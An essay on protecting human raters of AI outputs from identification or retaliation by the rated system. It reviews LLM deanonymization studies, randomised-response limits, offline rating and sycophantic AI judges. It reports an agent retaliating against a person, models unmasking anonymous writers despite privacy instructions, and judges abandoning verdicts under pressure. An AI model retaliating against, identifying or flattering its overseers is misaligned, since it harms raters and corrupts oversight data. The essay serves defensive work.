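A click on A or B reveals little about who made it, but some rating tasks also ask for a written reason, which may reveal more. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, which had never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Like a rater's written reason, a peer review is a judgement of someone else's work that the writer expects to stay anonymous.

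The model could identify a writer only when it already had information about them. It identified the author of 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people unfamiliar to it. On Reddit, it identified the author of 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there in that time. Most paid annotators have probably published too little for a model to recognise them from one comment.

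A system that ran the rating platform would have more information for identifying raters. It would know who was in the pool of raters. On a sample of the conference reviews, a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised Fable 5.2's success rate from 55% to 76%. The system might also have the raters' earlier comments or chats. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used language models to link online profiles belonging to the same person. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct.

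Other records can identify a rater without analyzing style. If someone complains in a chat at 10:14 and the platform records a low rating at 10:15, the times may link the two. Desai and colleagues saw the programming tool Claude Code quote its user's email address when attributing a text the user had written. They ran most of their tests through a connection that hid account details from the models.

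Removing names from a text does not make it anonymous. Anthropic published 1,250 of its AI-led interviews with professionals after redacting some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. Lermen and colleagues identified an estimated 9 of 33 scientists. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate was probably higher among the scientists because they had described research that anyone could look up.

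A developer might instead instruct the system not to identify anyone. Wen and Li tested this on artificial interviews based on real people. Privacy instructions reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching. Because the instructions mainly changed what the model reported, a rater who fears being identified by the system would have little reason to feel safer.

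Rewriting the raters' written reasons gives partial protection. Desai and colleagues had one AI model disguise the style of some private reviews, and two models' success rate at identifying the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. Not collecting written reasons would be safer, but the developer would lose the raters' explanations of their choices.

The system could also use past chats to get around a list experiment. If it can predict from them how many control statements a rater agrees with, it can subtract that number from the rater's count and infer their answer to the sensitive item. Even if control counts vary widely across raters, someone whose opinions are easy to predict may not be protected.

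### How protection wears away

Randomised response protects an answer even when the observer knows who gave it, but the protection weakens as the same person gives more answers. If each label is reversed with probability 0.25, a critic's label is critical 75% of the time and an admirer's is critical 25% of the time. One critical label therefore multiplies the odds that the rater is a critic by at most 0.75/0.25 = 3. If the reversals are independent, these factors multiply, so ten critical labels can raise the odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

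| Labels, all critical | Odds multiplied by up to | Chance of being a critic, if 50% at first | Chance of being a critic, if 1% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 3% |
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 21% |
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% | 71% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 99.8% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that critics always prefer the critical answer and admirers never do. If critics prefer it 80% of the time and admirers 20%, one label multiplies the odds by 1.86 and ten by about 490.

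The coins make ten critical labels in a row unlikely, even for a rater who always prefers the critical answer. But a critical label and a favourable one cancel out, so the observer needs only a surplus of ten critical labels. After 20 comparisons, such a rater will on average have produced 15 critical labels and five favourable ones, which also multiplies the odds by up to 59,000. Paid annotators could reach 20 comparisons in their first hour.

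One remedy is fixed noise. When the platform repeats a comparison, the rater gives the same randomised answer as before instead of tossing the coins again. Ten repeats then reveal no more than a single label would, but the developer also cannot use them to measure the rater's consistency. Each different comparison still needs a new toss.

The platform can also collect fewer sensitive labels from each person. Suppose it wants a rater's labels together to multiply the odds by no more than 3. It can collect one label with a reversal probability of 0.25. If it collects ten, each may multiply the odds by only 3^(1/10), or about 1.12, which requires a reversal probability of about 0.47.

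The single label is much more useful. When preferences are evenly split, it is worth 0.25 of an unprotected label, while the ten heavily randomised labels are worth only 0.03 in total. But it requires many raters. At one label each, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs would need 160,800 raters, or about 643,000 to make up for the noise.

The platform could also store each label without a worker ID, so that observers couldn't link one person's labels. Each label would then reveal only a small amount of information, unless the system could use writing style or timing to work out which labels came from the same person.

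Pooled release hides individual labels in a total. For example, the platform might tell the developer only that 612 of 1,000 raters preferred the frank answer. This is enough to train a Bradley–Terry reward model on that pair. But pooling requires several raters for every pair, and many datasets have only one rater per pair.

Totals can leak information through subtraction. If 60 of 100 raters choose the frank answer, and the total falls to 59 of 99 after one person leaves, anyone who knows who left also knows how that person voted. The platform can release each total only once, or add a little random noise to it. Someone must still count the individual labels, so pooling reassures raters only if they trust whoever does the counting.

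### What a developer can do that a pollster cannot

An AI developer has much more control over the system that raters may fear than a pollster has over a government, because a pollster cannot switch off the government's surveillance or decide what records it keeps. The drawbacks and remaining fears in this table are inferred, since no study has compared these measures among frightened raters.

| Measure | Main cost | Fear it leaves |
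|---|---|---|
| Have people rate saved outputs offline | Raters cannot test the system in conversation, and saved outputs become outdated during training | The employer or client still receives the ratings |
| Hide which system wrote each output | Raters cannot judge answers that depend on the system's identity | Raters may recognise the system or fear every system |
| Keep records from the system and out of later training data | Separate storage, access controls and staff | Raters may distrust the people who hold the records, or expect a leak |
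| Recruit raters with no stake | More recruitment, and less knowledge of how dependent users see the system | Raters may worry about AI in general |
| Use tasks with checkable answers | Preparing the answers, and leaving out matters of taste or tact | Raters may still fear whoever assesses their work |

Offline rating gives the strongest protection against immediate retaliation. The system writes its answers in advance, and people judge them on computers it cannot reach. An agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh could not respond to a decision it never received. The method works badly for long conversations, where a useful judgement may depend on how the system responds to the rater.

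Hiding which company's model wrote a text would do little against an AI judge, though human raters may be worse at recognising a company's style. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the three best models named the right company for about 98% or more of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The exact version was much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 got it right for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

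Some of the clues were simple. The models associated Claude with spaces around dashes and Gemini with a mix of curly and straight quotation marks. A platform could standardise punctuation before showing the outputs, though this would slightly change what people rate.

The developer can train on labels without names, so it never has to show the system who gave which rating. The developer must also keep the records out of future training data, including any dataset it publishes. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting text from the internet does not remove it from models that have already learned from it.

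An independent custodian could hold the records. For the study of conference reviews, Hal Daumé, one of the conference's former programme chairs, ran all the experiments so that the other researchers never received the reviews. A custodian of ratings would also have to avoid analysing them with the system being rated. One alternative is a small model run on the researchers' own servers, like the one Guven and colleagues used for their AI interviewer. Their interviewer malfunctioned on the first day, and they had to discard four interviews.

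Even perfect isolation helps only if raters believe in it. In Kazakhstan, a promise of confidentiality had no detectable effect on how often people refused to answer. A developer could let an outside auditor inspect the storage and publish the findings. This would cost more than a promise but give raters a better reason to believe the isolation is real.

Raters with no stake, meaning people who neither use the system nor need the work, may still have their own motives. In WashU's account of the bargaining experiments, the lead researcher warned that people training an AI might have aims other than fairness. Raters can also develop a stake as they come to rely on the income. Short contracts limit this, but the developer then has to train new people more often.

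Candid outsiders also cannot replace the people whose preferences matter. Someone who has never used a companion chatbot may judge its answers honestly and still misunderstand what its users want. Outsiders are more useful for judging factual errors or as a comparison group for raters who might be afraid.

Developers can replace some questions of opinion with checkable tasks. For example, when a rater compares two answers about an assistant's faults, the developer could list five faults found in testing and ask which of them each answer mentions, rather than which answer is better. A frightened rater could still give a false report, but a second person could check it against the text. How tactfully each answer explains the faults would still be a matter of preference.

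### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges have no wages to lose, and they can rate far more outputs than people can. But they may still give the verdict someone wants. Wu tested fifteen models as judges on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and explained why. In one condition, the experimenter then told it that the other answer was much better and added, "I think you should reconsider." Wu excluded two models because a coding error had changed their instructions. Across the other thirteen, the median rate at which models abandoned their original choice was 91.4%.

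The judges did not simply forget what they had chosen. When the experimenter calmly told them that they had picked the other answer, nine of the fifteen accepted the mistake in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. Some models relied on the reasons they had written to notice the mistake. When DeepSeek-R1 gave only its choice, its rate of accepting the mistake rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

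This compliance affects the data much as fear would, because the labels follow the wishes of whoever applies the pressure, but it isn't evidence that the models were afraid. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 91.4% figure may not apply to the best current judges.

Developers can avoid the problem Wu found by recording the judge's first verdict and ending the conversation there. This would not help if an output itself contained pressure, such as a claim that experts had already approved it. Wu did not test that, but a developer could by showing a judge the same answer with and without such a claim.

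AI judges trained on frightened raters' labels may copy the raters' false preferences, so they are better suited to neutral comparisons, such as recipes, and checkable tasks, such as arithmetic. If AI judges took over that work, the developer could spend more of its budget on recruiting people for the sensitive comparisons and ask each person for only one or two labels.
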